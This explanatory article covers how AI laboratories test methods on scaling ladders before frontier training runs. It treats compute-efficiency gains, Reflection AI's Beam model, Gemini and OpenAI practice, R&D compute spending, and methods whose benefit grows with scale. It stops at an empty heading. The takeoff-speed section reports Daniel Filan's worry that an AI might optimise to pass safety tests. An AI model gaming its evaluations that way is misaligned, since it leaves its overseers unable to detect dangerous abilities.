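# Staged scale-up experiments and the delay between an AI idea and its effect on frontier models

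## What is the delay, and why does it matter?

AI laboratories rarely put a new method straight into their largest model. Researchers first try it on small models that cost little to train, then on larger ones. If it keeps working, they save it for the laboratory's next big training run. The resulting model then goes through more training and safety tests before the public can use it. These steps make up the delay, which is the time between an idea's first successful test and its effect on frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time.

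The delay matters mostly because people have long disputed whether AI could improve very suddenly. If a brilliant idea could go into the strongest model a week after someone had it, the world might get no warning of what followed. Staged testing makes it harder to use an idea that quickly, but how much harder is less obvious and depends on how laboratories train models.

### Compute, loss and scaling laws

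Today's AI models are neural networks, which are layers of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. During training, an algorithm adjusts those strengths, called parameters, whenever the model makes a mistake. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that training uses. In pretraining, the first and usually longest stage, the model learns to predict text and other data, which engineers split into short pieces called tokens. Loss is the error in those predictions, so lower is better. Post-training is all the training after that, which turns a good predictor into a usable assistant or programmer.

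Beam, a model that the American company Reflection AI announced in October 2026, gives a sense of scale. According to the company's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Beam has 501.3 billion parameters, uses 23.4 billion of them on each token, and was pretrained on 23.8 trillion tokens. Its pretraining took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, by the common rule of thumb of six operations per active parameter per token.

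Researchers want a forecast before spending that much, and they can make one from cheaper models using a scaling law, a fitted formula for how loss falls as model size, data or training compute grows. In this example, which uses invented numbers, a model trained with 10²¹ FLOP has a loss of 2.60. Text is partly unpredictable, so 1.60 of that loss would remain however much the model was trained. The other 1.00 shrinks by a fifth each time compute grows tenfold. The third column shows a new method that does as well as the old one would with twice the compute.

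| Training compute (FLOP) | Loss, old method | Loss, new method |
|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | 2.60 | 2.54 |
| 10²² | 2.40 | 2.35 |
| 10²³ | 2.24 | 2.20 |
| 10²⁶ | 1.93 | 1.91 |

A laboratory that had trained only the three smaller models with the old method could draw the curve and forecast the fourth, using about a thousandth of the compute needed to train it. The new method has a compute-efficiency gain of 2, meaning that the old method would need twice as much training compute to match it. At the largest size, the new method improves loss by only 0.02, but this is as much as the laboratory would gain by doubling the compute of its biggest run. All of this assumes that the gain stays at 2 across a hundred-thousandfold increase in compute, and it may not.

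Loss also doesn't directly measure what people want a model to do, so a researcher may forecast loss quite well and still be unsure what the finished model will be able to do. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) regard the scaling of pretraining loss as well established, but the scaling of performance on tasks such as solving mathematical problems or writing software as under-explored. They measured success on such tasks by pass-at-k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct, and tried three formulas for predicting the most expensive model's success from cheaper models. One formula used training compute, another used model size and the amount of data, and the third used the likelihoods that the models assign to text.

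### One idea, from first test to release

Imagine a researcher at a large laboratory who thinks of a better way for a model's layers to pass information to one another.

She begins with a **small test**, training two models on the same data with the same compute, 10²¹ FLOP each, one with her change and one without. If the laboratory's next big run will use 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred training runs of this size would use only 0.1% of that, so she and her colleagues can test many ideas that fail. Her model comes out with the lower loss. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the difference could be luck, or the old design's hyperparameters (the settings, such as the learning rate, that researchers fix before training starts) could have been badly chosen.

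**Larger tests** follow, at perhaps 10²², 10²³ and 10²⁴ FLOP. Such a series of model sizes is called a scaling ladder, and each size is a rung. Laboratories organise this work differently, but several now describe it as a system rather than a matter of taste. Microsoft AI (2026) used a "scaling-focused framework" to make pretraining decisions for MAI-Thinking-1, which has a trillion total parameters. Poolside's *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a "Model Factory", a linked set of tools for data, training and evaluation that the company built to make model development an industrial process.

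A change that keeps its advantage at every scale tested must still get into a big pretraining run, where timing matters as much as merit. Engineers settle a model's architecture before the run starts and usually cannot alter it halfway through, so if the last test finishes a week too late, the idea waits for the next run. They are understandably cautious about what goes in, because so much money is at stake. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 independent experts helped write, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of US dollars.

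**Post-training** follows pretraining. A large part of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and an algorithm strengthens whatever led to success. For Beam, this took four weeks on about 10,500 of Nvidia's GB300 chips and more than 100 million attempts. Reflection AI also added a "midtraining" phase between pretraining and post-training to extend the amount of text the model can handle at once to a million tokens. A model with lower loss is a better starting point for these stages, but nobody can be certain that the full advantage of the researcher's idea will carry over to the finished product.

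An idea about post-training could have joined at this point without waiting for a new pretraining run. This route has become more important. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes a growing part of the improvement since January 2025 to post-training techniques and to extra computation when models are used, whereas earlier gains came largely from bigger models and more data and compute in initial training. The imaginary architecture change is therefore a slow case.

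**Safety evaluation** is next. Reflection AI assessed Beam for risks from biological and chemical weapons, cyber offence and loss of control, and outside firms, including Gray Swan and Irregular, ran their own tests before deployment. If the results are bad, developers may train the model further or delay it while they build safeguards. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons.

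The last stage is **release**, which can have more than one step when a company publishes its models' parameters for anyone to download. Reflection AI announced Beam on 5 October 2026 and published the model's parameters on 16 October, according to the newsletter Turing Post.

In real projects, these stages overlap. Teams prepare post-training tasks while pretraining is still running, and safety work can start well before a model is complete. Public accounts are also uneven. Companies have commercial reasons to keep their methods secret, and a technical report usually describes the final recipe without a dated history of each idea in it.

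### Capability inside the laboratory and in public

The researcher's idea raises internal and public capability at different times. Internal capability is what the laboratory's own staff can do with their best model. It rises once post-training has produced a usable model, or a little earlier if staff experiment with partly trained versions. Public capability rises only on release. Before both dates, the idea exists in small models that beat other small models but are much weaker than the products already on sale.

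Customers and most outside researchers have access only to released models, so their charts of AI progress show public capability. Someone who worries that AI will speed up AI research needs to know when a capability first exists inside a laboratory, because the laboratory can use an unreleased model to help develop the next one. Public and internal progress can also follow different patterns. If a company improved its models steadily for a year but released none of them until the end, the public would see a sudden jump. A sudden internal advance could also look gradual from outside if the company released the new abilities a few at a time.

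### Could one insight cause a sudden jump?

People argued about this long before laboratories had scaling ladders. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes a disagreement between the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI. Hanson expected an AI revolution to resemble the agricultural and industrial ones, in which many people's inventions built on each other over decades or longer and no single moment counted as the change. Yudkowsky expected it to be extremely fast because he thought that once researchers had human-like AI, more compute and the AIs' own contributions would soon carry it far beyond human intelligence. A single clever idea is one way something like this could start, though the mechanism he described is broader.

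In a comment in *Quick Nate/Eliezer comments on discontinuity*, Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, says that by a discontinuity she usually means one system doing much better than the previous one. In her view, an abrupt improvement partway through a single model's training matters only if it makes the finished system discontinuously better than its predecessor. Whether a new system counts as a jump by this definition depends largely on which system came before it, and staged testing changes that by putting other systems in between.

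History offers some reason to expect few jumps. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* reports that the base rate of large technological discontinuities "appears to be low". It excludes cases where something goes from not existing to existing, since every measure that starts at zero must do that once. It also considers reasons why artificial general intelligence (AGI) might be an exception. For example, humans are vastly more successful than other hominids although little evolutionary time separates them, which suggests that small design changes can sometimes bring very large returns.

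One explanation for why jumps have been rare in AI comes from the discussion under Daniel Filan's post *Security Mindset and Takeoff Speeds* (27 October 2020). The post is a stylised transcript of a 2018 conversation between Filan and Rohin Shah, who were then graduate students at CHAI, a centre for AI safety research at Berkeley. Shah argued that AI would probably improve gradually. The first system with some untested dangerous ability would then be the weakest system that could have it, and its developers could notice the ability while the harm was minor, switch the system off and fix the problem. Filan was less confident in the testing because the AI might be optimising to pass the tests.

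A commenter on the post doubted that progress would be gradual, and gave the example of BERT, a 2018 language model built on the transformer design. With little data, BERT was not much better than the older recurrent networks, but it improved more with scale. The commenter argued that a laboratory might therefore put 100 or even 10,000 times the compute into something similar just to see what happened. Someone replied that there would be little reason to go straight to 10,000 times when a trial at 100 times would add only 1% to the cost, and that major research insights had not usually caused major discontinuities in the past.

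The next comment accepted that direct jumps from insight are rare and offered a partial explanation: "things get tried at small scale first". A new insight receives more and more resources until it eventually overtakes the old state of the art. GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 transformer model, looks like a jump due to insight when compared with a good recurrent network from 2018, but the models in between show gradual improvement.

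This explanation comes from a short comment with one example and no measurements, and the commenter did not find it especially comforting. The commenter asked what happens if a safety alarm goes off when a company is partway through scaling up "the hot new algorithm", and suggested that progress may already be too fast by then for people to adapt. If jumps have been rare partly because laboratories run small tests first, the historical record would also be a poorer guide to a future in which laboratories had less need to do so.

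The delay raises three separate questions. The first is how long it lasts, and the answer may be very different for a new architecture and a new post-training technique. The second is whether it smooths progress, which depends on what is released in the meantime. A two-year delay would smooth nothing for the public if a single release then delivered the entire gain, while a delay of a few months could smooth a good deal if stronger models came out along the way. The third is whether anyone can shorten it, which depends on which stages take up the time and whether researchers can predict the results of large runs well enough to skip the intermediate-scale experiments. Under Shah's argument, skipping them could mean losing a chance to notice a dangerous ability in a model too weak to do much harm.

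## How does a laboratory carry a new method from small models to its largest?

Reflection AI published a fairly full account of how it decided what went into Beam. The account describes how a proposed change moved from the smallest test model to the final pretraining run, gives the formula the company used to judge each result, and shows how much of a result the company attributed to chance.

### The rungs of Beam's ladder

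Beam is a mixture-of-experts model. Most of its layers contain 256 small sub-networks, or experts, and a router sends each token through eight of them, so only a small share of the model's parameters are active at a time. Training compute depends on these active parameters, so Reflection AI sizes its rungs by them. The ladder goes from about 300 million active parameters to 6 billion, and the next step up is Beam. Every rung has the same ratio of width to depth, so a larger rung is a scaled-up copy of a smaller one.

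Within any comparison, every rung also trains on the same number of tokens per active parameter. Otherwise a researcher who saw a benefit fade on the larger rungs could not tell whether the size of the model or the relative amount of data was responsible. The rule is expensive, though. Doubling the model also doubles the tokens, so compute goes up fourfold. Beam's final run used about 1,000 tokens per active parameter, and if the ladder used the same ratio, the costs would be roughly these:

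| Active parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Share of final run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 billion | 0.3 trillion | 5.5 × 10²⁰ | 1/6,100 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.5 trillion | 1.5 × 10²¹ | 1/2,200 |
| 6 billion | 6.1 trillion | 2.2 × 10²³ | 1/15 |
| 23.4 billion | 23.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 1 |

The company found little signal in models with fewer than 0.5 billion active parameters, which sets a minimum on the compute a useful experiment needs. A hundred tests at 0.5 billion would use less than 5% of the final run's compute, but a thousand would use nearly half of it. At the largest test size, 15 tests would use as much compute as Beam's pretraining.

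### Making a small run resemble the large one

Small models are informative only if they resemble the large one in the ways that affect the result. They can differ in how well their hyperparameters are tuned. The learning rate controls how far each training step moves the parameters, and weight decay keeps shrinking them so that they don't grow without limit. The best values change with the size of the model and the length of training, so a team that used the same values at every size would be comparing well-tuned models with badly tuned ones.

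Reflection AI fitted a formula for the best peak learning rate:

best learning rate = K × N^(−α) × D^(−0.32) × B^(0.5)

Here N is the number of active parameters (excluding those that convert tokens into numbers), D is the number of training tokens, and B is the batch size, the amount of text the model processes before each adjustment. The company took the exponents for D and B from earlier research. With these exponents, the learning rate falls by about half when the data grows tenfold and doubles when the batch size grows fourfold. The company used experiments on the lower rungs to fit both K and α and a similar pair for weight decay.

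Testing every combination of six learning rates and six weight decays would take 36 runs for each model size. The company worked out how to vary the two settings together, so that six runs were enough to find the best learning rate. It had planned a second set of runs to find the best overall magnitude for the parameters, but the magnitude turned out to make little difference to the loss.

A subtler problem is that small tests can hide the effect of repeating data. Beam's pretraining mixture contained 13.7 trillion unique tokens, and the final run used 23.8 trillion, so the model saw each token 1.7 times on average. For code, the average was 2.3 times. A 300-million-parameter model needs so little text that it could train on this mixture without repeating any. A method that discards a lot of mediocre text would therefore look better in small tests than it should, because there would always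 be new good text to replace what it discarded. The final run would have to repeat good text instead.

To avoid this, the company shrinks the collection in proportion to the run, a method it calls data-limited subsampling. A rung that trains on 1/78 of Beam's tokens gets 1/78 of each source. For code, this means about 47 billion unique tokens instead of 3.6 trillion, and the small model trains on them 2.3 times, as Beam does. Each larger rung keeps every document from the smaller rungs' samples and adds more, which removes one source of chance differences between rungs.

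### From a lower loss to a compute-efficiency gain

Before testing any changes, Reflection AI trains its existing recipe, the baseline, on each rung and fits a scaling law to the results:

L(C) = aC^b + c

C is training compute, and L is the loss on text the model did not train on. The constant c is the loss that remains no matter how much compute is used, like the 1.60 in the opening section's example. The rest, aC^b, is the reducible loss, and b is negative.

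Now suppose that someone trains a model with a new method, using compute C, and measures a loss of L. Let C\* be the compute that the baseline would need to reach the same loss. Then:

aC\*^b + c = L

C\*^b = (L − c)/a

C\* = ((L − c)/a)^(1/b)

Dividing C\* by the compute that the new method actually used gives the compute-efficiency gain, which the company calls compute efficiency (CE):

CE = C\*/C = (1/C) × ((L − c)/a)^(1/b)

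A CE of 1 means the change made no difference.

There is a simpler form. If the new method cuts reducible loss by a fraction x, then L − c equals (1 − x)aC^b. Putting this into the formula makes a and C cancel out:

CE = (1 − x)^(1/b)

If b is −0.05 (an illustrative value, not Beam's own), then 1/b is −20. To match a 1% cut in reducible loss, the old method would need 0.99^(−20) ≈ 1.22 times the compute, or about 22% more. The invented table in the opening section has a steeper curve, with b at about −0.10, so the old method would need only 11% more. A given improvement is worth more on a flatter curve because the old method would have to add more compute to match it.

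This also makes it easy to mistake luck for progress. Two runs of the same recipe end with slightly different losses because each starts from different random numbers, and the choice of text used to measure the loss adds noise. Reflection AI found that a change in compute efficiency had to be larger than 5%, in either direction, to be statistically significant. With b = −0.05, a 5% gain cuts reducible loss by only about 0.24%. For a model with a loss of 2.60, of which 1.60 is irreducible, the loss would drop from 2.6000 to 2.5976.

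Routine precautions matter at this level of precision. The company fixes the order of its training data before a run starts, so that a repeated or restarted run uses the same text in the same order. It also fits a separate baseline curve for each set of validation text. An error in one of those curves would distort the apparent value of every change researchers compared with it.

### Which changes get in

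Reflection AI accepted a change only if it reliably raised compute efficiency across the model sizes it tested, kept training stable, and did not worsen results on downstream evaluations, which test the finished model's abilities. It applied this standard to changes in the data mixture and numerical precision as well as the training recipe.

One example is the classifier that scored web pages for quality, so that Beam could be trained on better pages more often. Researchers compared their own classifier with an open one from DCLM, a public project on training data. On general web text, their classifier had an average compute efficiency of 1.35 across the ladder. With b = −0.05, this cuts reducible loss by about 1.5%. They also measured loss on code and on scientific and technical text, where they expected no effect because they had changed only the English web data. A large gain there would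 have suggested a problem with the comparison.

The researchers had already ranked the classifiers using less compute, by checking how well their scores agreed with existing judgements of quality. According to the company, the ranking also held on the ladder. At least for this kind of choice, a laboratory may be able to screen candidates without training a language model on the text each one selects.

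Deciding how much web text to keep took more judgement. The researchers had sorted the text into 20 quality tiers. In the smallest tests, models did best on the top three tiers alone, but in the largest tests they did best on the top six. The final run would be much longer than any of the tests, so the company extrapolated from this trend and kept nine tiers, or 45% of the web tokens. With the number of tiers fixed, the researchers tried different ways of repeating the better pages more often, and the best gave about 10% higher compute efficiency than sampling all the pages equally.

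A change that passes when tested alone can still fail when combined with others. Reflection AI therefore bundled many proposals from time to time and trained a model of the next-largest size with all of them. If the result was in line with the scaling projection, the combined recipe became the new baseline that later proposals had to beat.

If four independent changes each have a compute efficiency of 1.10, a bundle of all four should give about 1.46. If the bundle reached only 1.25, two of the changes might be doing the same job, or one might be making another worse. Researchers would then have to take the bundle apart to find out. Bundling also lets the midtraining and post-training teams see how the latest pretraining recipe affects their work before the final run. However, an individual idea may have to wait until enough other proposals are ready, and combining many gains in one step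 may make the difference between successive models look larger.

Midtraining had a looser procedure. Researchers tested individual data sources on smaller models and in shorter runs, taking half of the data in each test from the stable mixture of the previous large run and half from the new source. They could even add new data to a pretraining run that had already begun. The company's system does this by keeping the data the model has already seen and replanning the rest. The company calls this tail-patching, and it can't be used to introduce a different architecture.

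### How researchers at Google and OpenAI choose what to scale

In February 2025, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed Jeff Dean and Noam Shazeer, two leaders of Gemini, Google's family of AI models. Dean described a process much like Beam's. Researchers look for ideas that work well at small scale, check them at medium scale, try those that still work in larger experiments, and finally add a group of them to the model's recipe. Most ideas fail early, and Shazeer joked that even a brilliant person's idea that is certain to work has a 2% chance of working.

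Fast testing matters because so many ideas fail. Shazeer's dream is to think of an idea in the morning, code it and have first results within a day, which he considers very achievable at small scale. Dean added that an experiment might take an hour or two, "not two weeks".

Dean also said that it was very helpful to have a problem at 1/1000th scale, vet 100,000 ideas on it and then scale up the promising ones. The compute this would take depends on what he meant by scale. If each test used a thousandth of the final run's compute, 100,000 tests would use as much as 100 final runs. If the model and its data were each a thousand times smaller, each test would use a millionth of the compute, and all 100,000 would use a tenth of one final run's. But a model a thousand times smaller than Beam would have only 23 million active parameters, far below the size at which Reflection AI found a useful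 signal. Dean was speaking loosely, and Google's models may well be larger than Beam. Still, a laboratory can't test more ideas simply by shrinking the tests.

Patel asked how often improvements fail to work well together, and Shazeer answered, "It happens 50% of the time." This was an offhand estimate, but it applied to ideas that had already passed some tough tests. Dean explained that most ideas disappoint in their first experiment, so researchers never try to combine them. The others have looked promising on their own at larger scales before anyone combines them. His example of an unexpected interaction involved a new way of feeding in video data and a new way of updating the model's parameters, which might seem unrelated.

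A method may be left out despite good results if it adds too much complexity. Shazeer said that complexity makes a system slower and riskier, so the team tries to keep the combined system clean, though every researcher naturally wants their own invention included. Beam's researchers define compute efficiency by counting arithmetic operations, so a change could score well and still leave chips idle or take engineers months to maintain.

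Problems also become harder to diagnose as models grow. Shazeer said that bad data, or quantization (storing numbers with less precision) that has gone slightly too far, could make a model a little worse without anyone noticing, because neural networks tolerate so many mistakes. He said that a bug usually does nothing, sometimes does harm and occasionally improves the model, so that researchers discover something new by accident. At the largest scale he described "N = 1 experiments", in which a group of brilliant people study a single run to work out why it is or isn't working.

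The Gemini leaders described much the same culture in a May 2026 conversation, which The Transcript Desk published as *Gemini co-leads on project origins and what's next*. Many people run small experiments and present the results, and colleagues suggest combining the promising ones. The leaders also stressed using shared research compute well. One reason for starting Gemini was that Google had been splitting its ideas and compute among separate teams. The leaders found evaluation surprisingly difficult, particularly finding measures that agree with what users think. This is a problem for any acceptance rule that relies on downstream tests, since a change could pass all of them without improving anything users care about.

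All this takes a lot of people. TeamDay's *Inside Gemini 3* quotes Sebastian Borgeaud, who helped lead the model's pretraining, saying that perhaps 150 to 200 people worked on it day to day. They spent much of their time running experiments, monitoring them and collecting results. He considered forming hypotheses and designing new experiments the interesting part, and hoped that AI agents would soon take over more of the rest.

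Individual gains can be small. According to notes that an attendee, gdymind, took at a question-and-answer session, the innovations in Gemini 3 came from many small ideas, each contributing perhaps 3%, 5% or 8%. It is unclear what these percentages measure. If they refer to compute efficiency, a 3% gain would be too small to stand out from the noise in a test like Beam's, and researchers might need to repeat the experiment several times to confirm it. But a dozen independent gains of 5% would together multiply compute efficiency by about 1.8.

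OpenAI's researchers have talked more about preparing for the final training run than about picking individual ideas. The web page *GPT 4.5*, a set of notes on their discussion of that model, quotes one of them as saying "we had a number of very large de-risking runs". According to ZenML's *Training and deploying GPT-4.5*, a software company's summary, these runs were meant to validate the team's approaches before the final training. The summary also reports that the machine-learning and systems teams worked together from the start, and that the limits of the computing system directly influenced the model's architecture.

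These runs seem to have been more like rehearsals than comparisons with a baseline. A method can lower loss at every model size tested and still be unusable if it fails when spread across several computer clusters, and a large trial is a good way to find out whether it does. Even so, training performance in the early days of GPT-4.5's final run was far below prediction, according to the notes in *GPT 4.5*. Engineers kept making improvements during the run, and the estimated time to completion fell from about two years to a more manageable figure.

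### How far Beam can stand for closed laboratories

Beam is probably a good guide to the order of events at Google and OpenAI. Dean and Shazeer describe small tests, larger tests of the ideas that did well, and then trials of those ideas in combination. OpenAI also ran large trials before committing to its final model. These accounts are less exact than a technical report, and several come from other people's notes or edited transcripts, but they agree on the general pattern.

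Beam's numbers are much less transferable. A company with a larger compute budget could afford more rungs or repeat its tests to detect gains below 5%. Its top rung could also use much more or much less than a fifteenth of the final run's compute. Beam's designers relied heavily on ideas that others had already shown could work. They took their method of attention normalisation from published research and most of their system for balancing work among the experts from the Chinese company DeepSeek. A laboratory at the frontier presumably tests more ideas that nobody has tried at scale, and more of them should fail. Beam's final loss matched the prediction from its ladder, but a company has more reason to publish a detailed account when a project goes well.

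Another way to study closed laboratories is to look at their spending. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, written for the research organisation Epoch AI, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated how much of three companies' research and development (R&D) compute budgets went on the final training of released models. Epoch AI had already produced the OpenAI estimate.

| Company | Period of spending | R&D compute spending | Share on final runs |
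|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

MiniMax and Z.ai are Chinese AI companies that disclosed their R&D compute spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Denain and Wu matched each company's spending to the models it released over a period starting one quarter later, because companies pay for most of the computing before a release. They then estimated the cost of training those models, counting post-training as well as pretraining:

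cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second of a chip × share of peak achieved × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

A training run of 10²⁴ FLOP on Nvidia H800 chips would take about 1.1 million chip-hours if the chips achieved 25% of their peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. At $2 per chip-hour, the run would cost about $2.2 million. Neither the price nor the share of peak is known exactly, so the researchers repeated the calculation 50,000 times with different plausible values.

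The results are quite uncertain. One video model, Hailuo 02, makes up about 40% of MiniMax's estimated training costs, and it could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share of spending going to final runs would fall to 12.2%, but this understates the share for its other models because the total still includes research on Hailuo. Z.ai's R&D spending figure covers outside computing services but not hardware it owns, so its true share may be lower than 12.3%.

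Denain and Wu considered whether companies behind the frontier need fewer experiments because they can learn what works from the leaders. MiniMax's higher share fits this idea, but Z.ai's is close to OpenAI's, and three companies are too few to settle the question.

The other 90% of OpenAI's spending covers synthetic data, basic research and unreleased models as well as the company's scaling ladder. Experiments also account for a smaller share of FLOP than of dollars, because failed jobs, debugging and waiting between runs often make them use chips less efficiently than final runs do. But the remainder is so large that experiments could easily cost more than final runs. If only a fifth of it had gone on testing methods at different scales, OpenAI would have spent nearly twice as much on those tests as on final training.

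None of this establishes how long the delay is. A hundred small experiments run side by side may cost a great deal but finish in a day, whereas a few large ones that must run one after another could take months.

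## Why can a method's benefit change as models grow?

Some methods' compute-efficiency gains shrink as training compute grows, while others' get larger. Both kinds of method are scale-dependent, and they are the main reason laboratories need a scaling ladder. If every method had the same gain at every size, researchers could measure it on a small model, repeat the test a few times to rule out luck, and put the method straight into the next big run.

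The table below compares three invented methods. The first has a constant gain of 1.3. The second has a gain of 1.4 at 10²⁰ FLOP, which falls by 0.1 with each tenfold increase in compute. The third has a gain of 0.9 at 10¹⁹ FLOP, which makes it worse than the old method, but its gain grows by a factor of 1.2 with each tenfold increase.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Constant gain | Shrinking gain | Growing gain |
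|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ | 1.3 | 1.5 | 0.90 |
| 10²⁰ | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.08 |
| 10²¹ | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.30 |
| 10²² | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.56 |
| 10²³ | 1.3 | 1.1 | 1.87 |
| 10²⁴ | 1.3 | 1.0 | 2.24 |
| 10²⁵ | 1.3 | 0.9 | 2.69 |

All three are worth 1.3 at 10²¹ FLOP, so a researcher who tested them only at that size could not tell them apart.

A team could easily accept the shrinking method by mistake. It beats the old method in every test up to 10²³ FLOP, gives no benefit at 10²⁴, and does harm after that. The largest tests on Beam's ladder used about 2.2 × 10²³ FLOP, where this method would still have a gain of about 1.07, or 7%, just above the 5% that Reflection AI needed to rule out chance. In Beam's final run, its gain would have been about 0.95. A careful team would probably notice the decline from rung to rung and leave the method out.

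The method whose benefit grows with scale is more likely to be lost. It fails the first test, and few researchers would pay for a run a hundred times larger to retest a method that had just made a model worse. By 10²⁵ FLOP it would have been worth about 2.7, but nobody would know unless someone tried it again with more compute. A ladder is much better at catching methods whose benefit shrinks than at recovering those whose benefit grows, because only methods that pass the lower rungs are tested on the upper ones.

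### How two scaling laws produce a changing gain

Suppose the old method's loss follows the scaling law aC^b + c, as in Beam's baseline, and the new method's loss follows a′C^(b′) + c. The old method needs compute C\* to match a new-method model trained with compute C, so:

aC\*^b = a′C^(b′)

C\* = (a′/a)^(1/b) × C^(b′/b)

CE = C\*/C = (a′/a)^(1/b) × C^(b′/b − 1)

If the exponents b and b′ are equal, the last term is 1 and the gain is constant. In that case, the new curve is lower than the old one but equally steep. The gain grows with compute if the new curve is steeper and shrinks if it is flatter.

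A small difference between the exponents is enough to change the gain. If b is −0.050 and b′ is −0.052, the gain grows by about 10% for each tenfold increase in compute, and by almost 60% over a hundred-thousandfold increase. Such a small difference in exponents would be very hard to detect from two neighbouring rungs.

### The transformer's growing advantage

The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, is the clearest example of a method whose benefit grows as models get larger. It replaced the LSTM (long short-term memory network), a recurrent network that processes text one token at a time and carries a running summary forward. A transformer uses a mechanism called attention to access earlier tokens directly.

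Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, measured how the transformer's advantage over the LSTM changes with compute. They trained transformers of about 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of about 1.6 million to 20.5 million on the same web text, and tuned the learning rate separately for each design. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a reducible loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5.

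Their fitted exponents were −0.067 for the LSTM and −0.093 for the transformer. By the formula above, the transformer's gain grows by a factor of about 2.4 for each tenfold increase in training compute. The researchers estimated the gain to be about 77 at the compute levels of 2017, when the transformer first appeared.

They also built a "retro" transformer, which reversed four later improvements: the activation function (the simple calculation inside each processing unit), the normalisation method, how the model represents word order, and the learning-rate schedule. Its exponent was −0.089, close enough to the modern version's −0.093 that the researchers treated the gain from the four improvements as constant. If this small gap is real, though, the gain would grow by about 11% with each tenfold increase in compute.

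The retro model also shows that separate tests can badly mispredict the effect of a combination. Multiplying the gains of the four improvements, measured one at a time, predicts a combined gain of 3.55 times, but together they gave only 1.33 times. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it might run worse than it did in the Model T because the other parts don't suit it. Removing one modern component from a modern model may likewise do more damage than that component contributed. However, the 1.33 comes from fitted curves, and individual training curves gave 2.7, so the shortfall could be much smaller.

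The researchers then estimated total progress in training methods by extrapolating to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their compute budget for 2023. An LSTM trained with the old methods would need about 3,360 times as much compute as a 2023 model to reach the same loss. The total comes from three multipliers:

- 352 from replacing LSTMs with transformers
- 3.7 from a 2022 revision of how to divide compute between model size and data
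- 2.6 from all the improvements they treated as constant

At a fixed 10¹⁶ FLOP, the same discoveries give only about a 20-fold improvement, less than the 32-fold improvement that the researchers attribute to ten years of Moore's law, the historical trend in computer hardware. Ho and colleagues had earlier estimated, from hundreds of published language models, that algorithmic progress between 2012 and 2023 was 22,000-fold. If Gundlach's team is right, most of that progress was available only to people who were also increasing their compute.

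*Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, an essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies advanced AI, gives figures for 2017 to 2025 that seem to come from an earlier version of the paper. Methods became 21,400 times more efficient with compute growing as it did, doubling in efficiency about every 7 months. With compute held at 10¹⁸ FLOP, they became 155 times more efficient, doubling about every 13 months, and most of that gain came from the switch to transformers.

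These totals are very uncertain. The largest transformer in the scaling experiments used about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, assuming six operations per parameter per token, so the 2023 estimate extrapolates roughly 65,000-fold beyond it. When the researchers made the gap between the two exponents 25% smaller or larger, holding the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. They also acknowledge that far more work has gone into scaling transformers than LSTMs, and that better hyperparameters might have helped the LSTMs. Their evidence that the transformer's gain grows is considerably stronger than their evidence for its eventual size.

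When a method's gain grows with scale, the measured speed of progress also depends on the baseline. Suppose a laboratory makes no discoveries for five years but trains a larger transformer every year. Its methods seem to become more efficient each year when compared with an LSTM, because the transformer's advantage keeps growing, but not when compared with an ordinary transformer. In Gundlach's example, the first comparison shows an improvement of about 63% a year and the second shows none.

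### Were the mixture-of-experts gains constant?

Gundlach and colleagues didn't test mixture-of-experts models, the type that Beam belongs to. They took a constant gain of 2 from earlier studies, the largest gain they treated as constant. Forethought replies that this gain also grows with compute and is probably larger than 2, so the paper may understate how much progress depends on scale.

*Towards Greater Leverage* (2025) draws on more than 300 trained models to measure efficiency leverage, the computational advantage of a mixture-of-experts model over an equivalent dense model, which uses all its parameters on every token. This leverage followed a power law in training compute and in the share of parameters active at a time. The researchers used the law to design a model with 17.5 billion parameters, which achieved a leverage of more than 7, as they had predicted.

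Forethought puts the gain in that study at 7 for 10²² FLOP. It also cites *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture-of-Experts*, which estimated a gain of 20 at only 10²⁰ FLOP. It isn't clear which estimate is more accurate, but in both the gain grows with compute. Gundlach's team accepts that newer ways of choosing the number of experts may be scale-dependent, though their study only covered innovations through 2023.

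If many of the best methods help more as models grow, bigger budgets would make them both easier to find and more valuable. Forethought imagines a world where nobody had invented the transformer before 2026. By then, even a badly built transformer would beat an LSTM so clearly that researchers could hardly miss it. For an idea like this, the delay between its first test and its use in a frontier model may depend mostly on how soon someone can afford a large enough experiment.

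In the usual economic model, AI capability equals algorithm quality multiplied by training compute, so doubling either doubles capability. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme case in which better algorithms help only while there is enough compute to use them. If compute is 100 and algorithm quality is 50, raising quality to 100 doubles capability, but raising it to 1,000 does nothing more until compute also grows. The paper treats it as conclusively established that past progress favoured large scales, which seems too confident given how far Gundlach's estimates extrapolate from very small models.

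### Faster optimizers and shrinking gains

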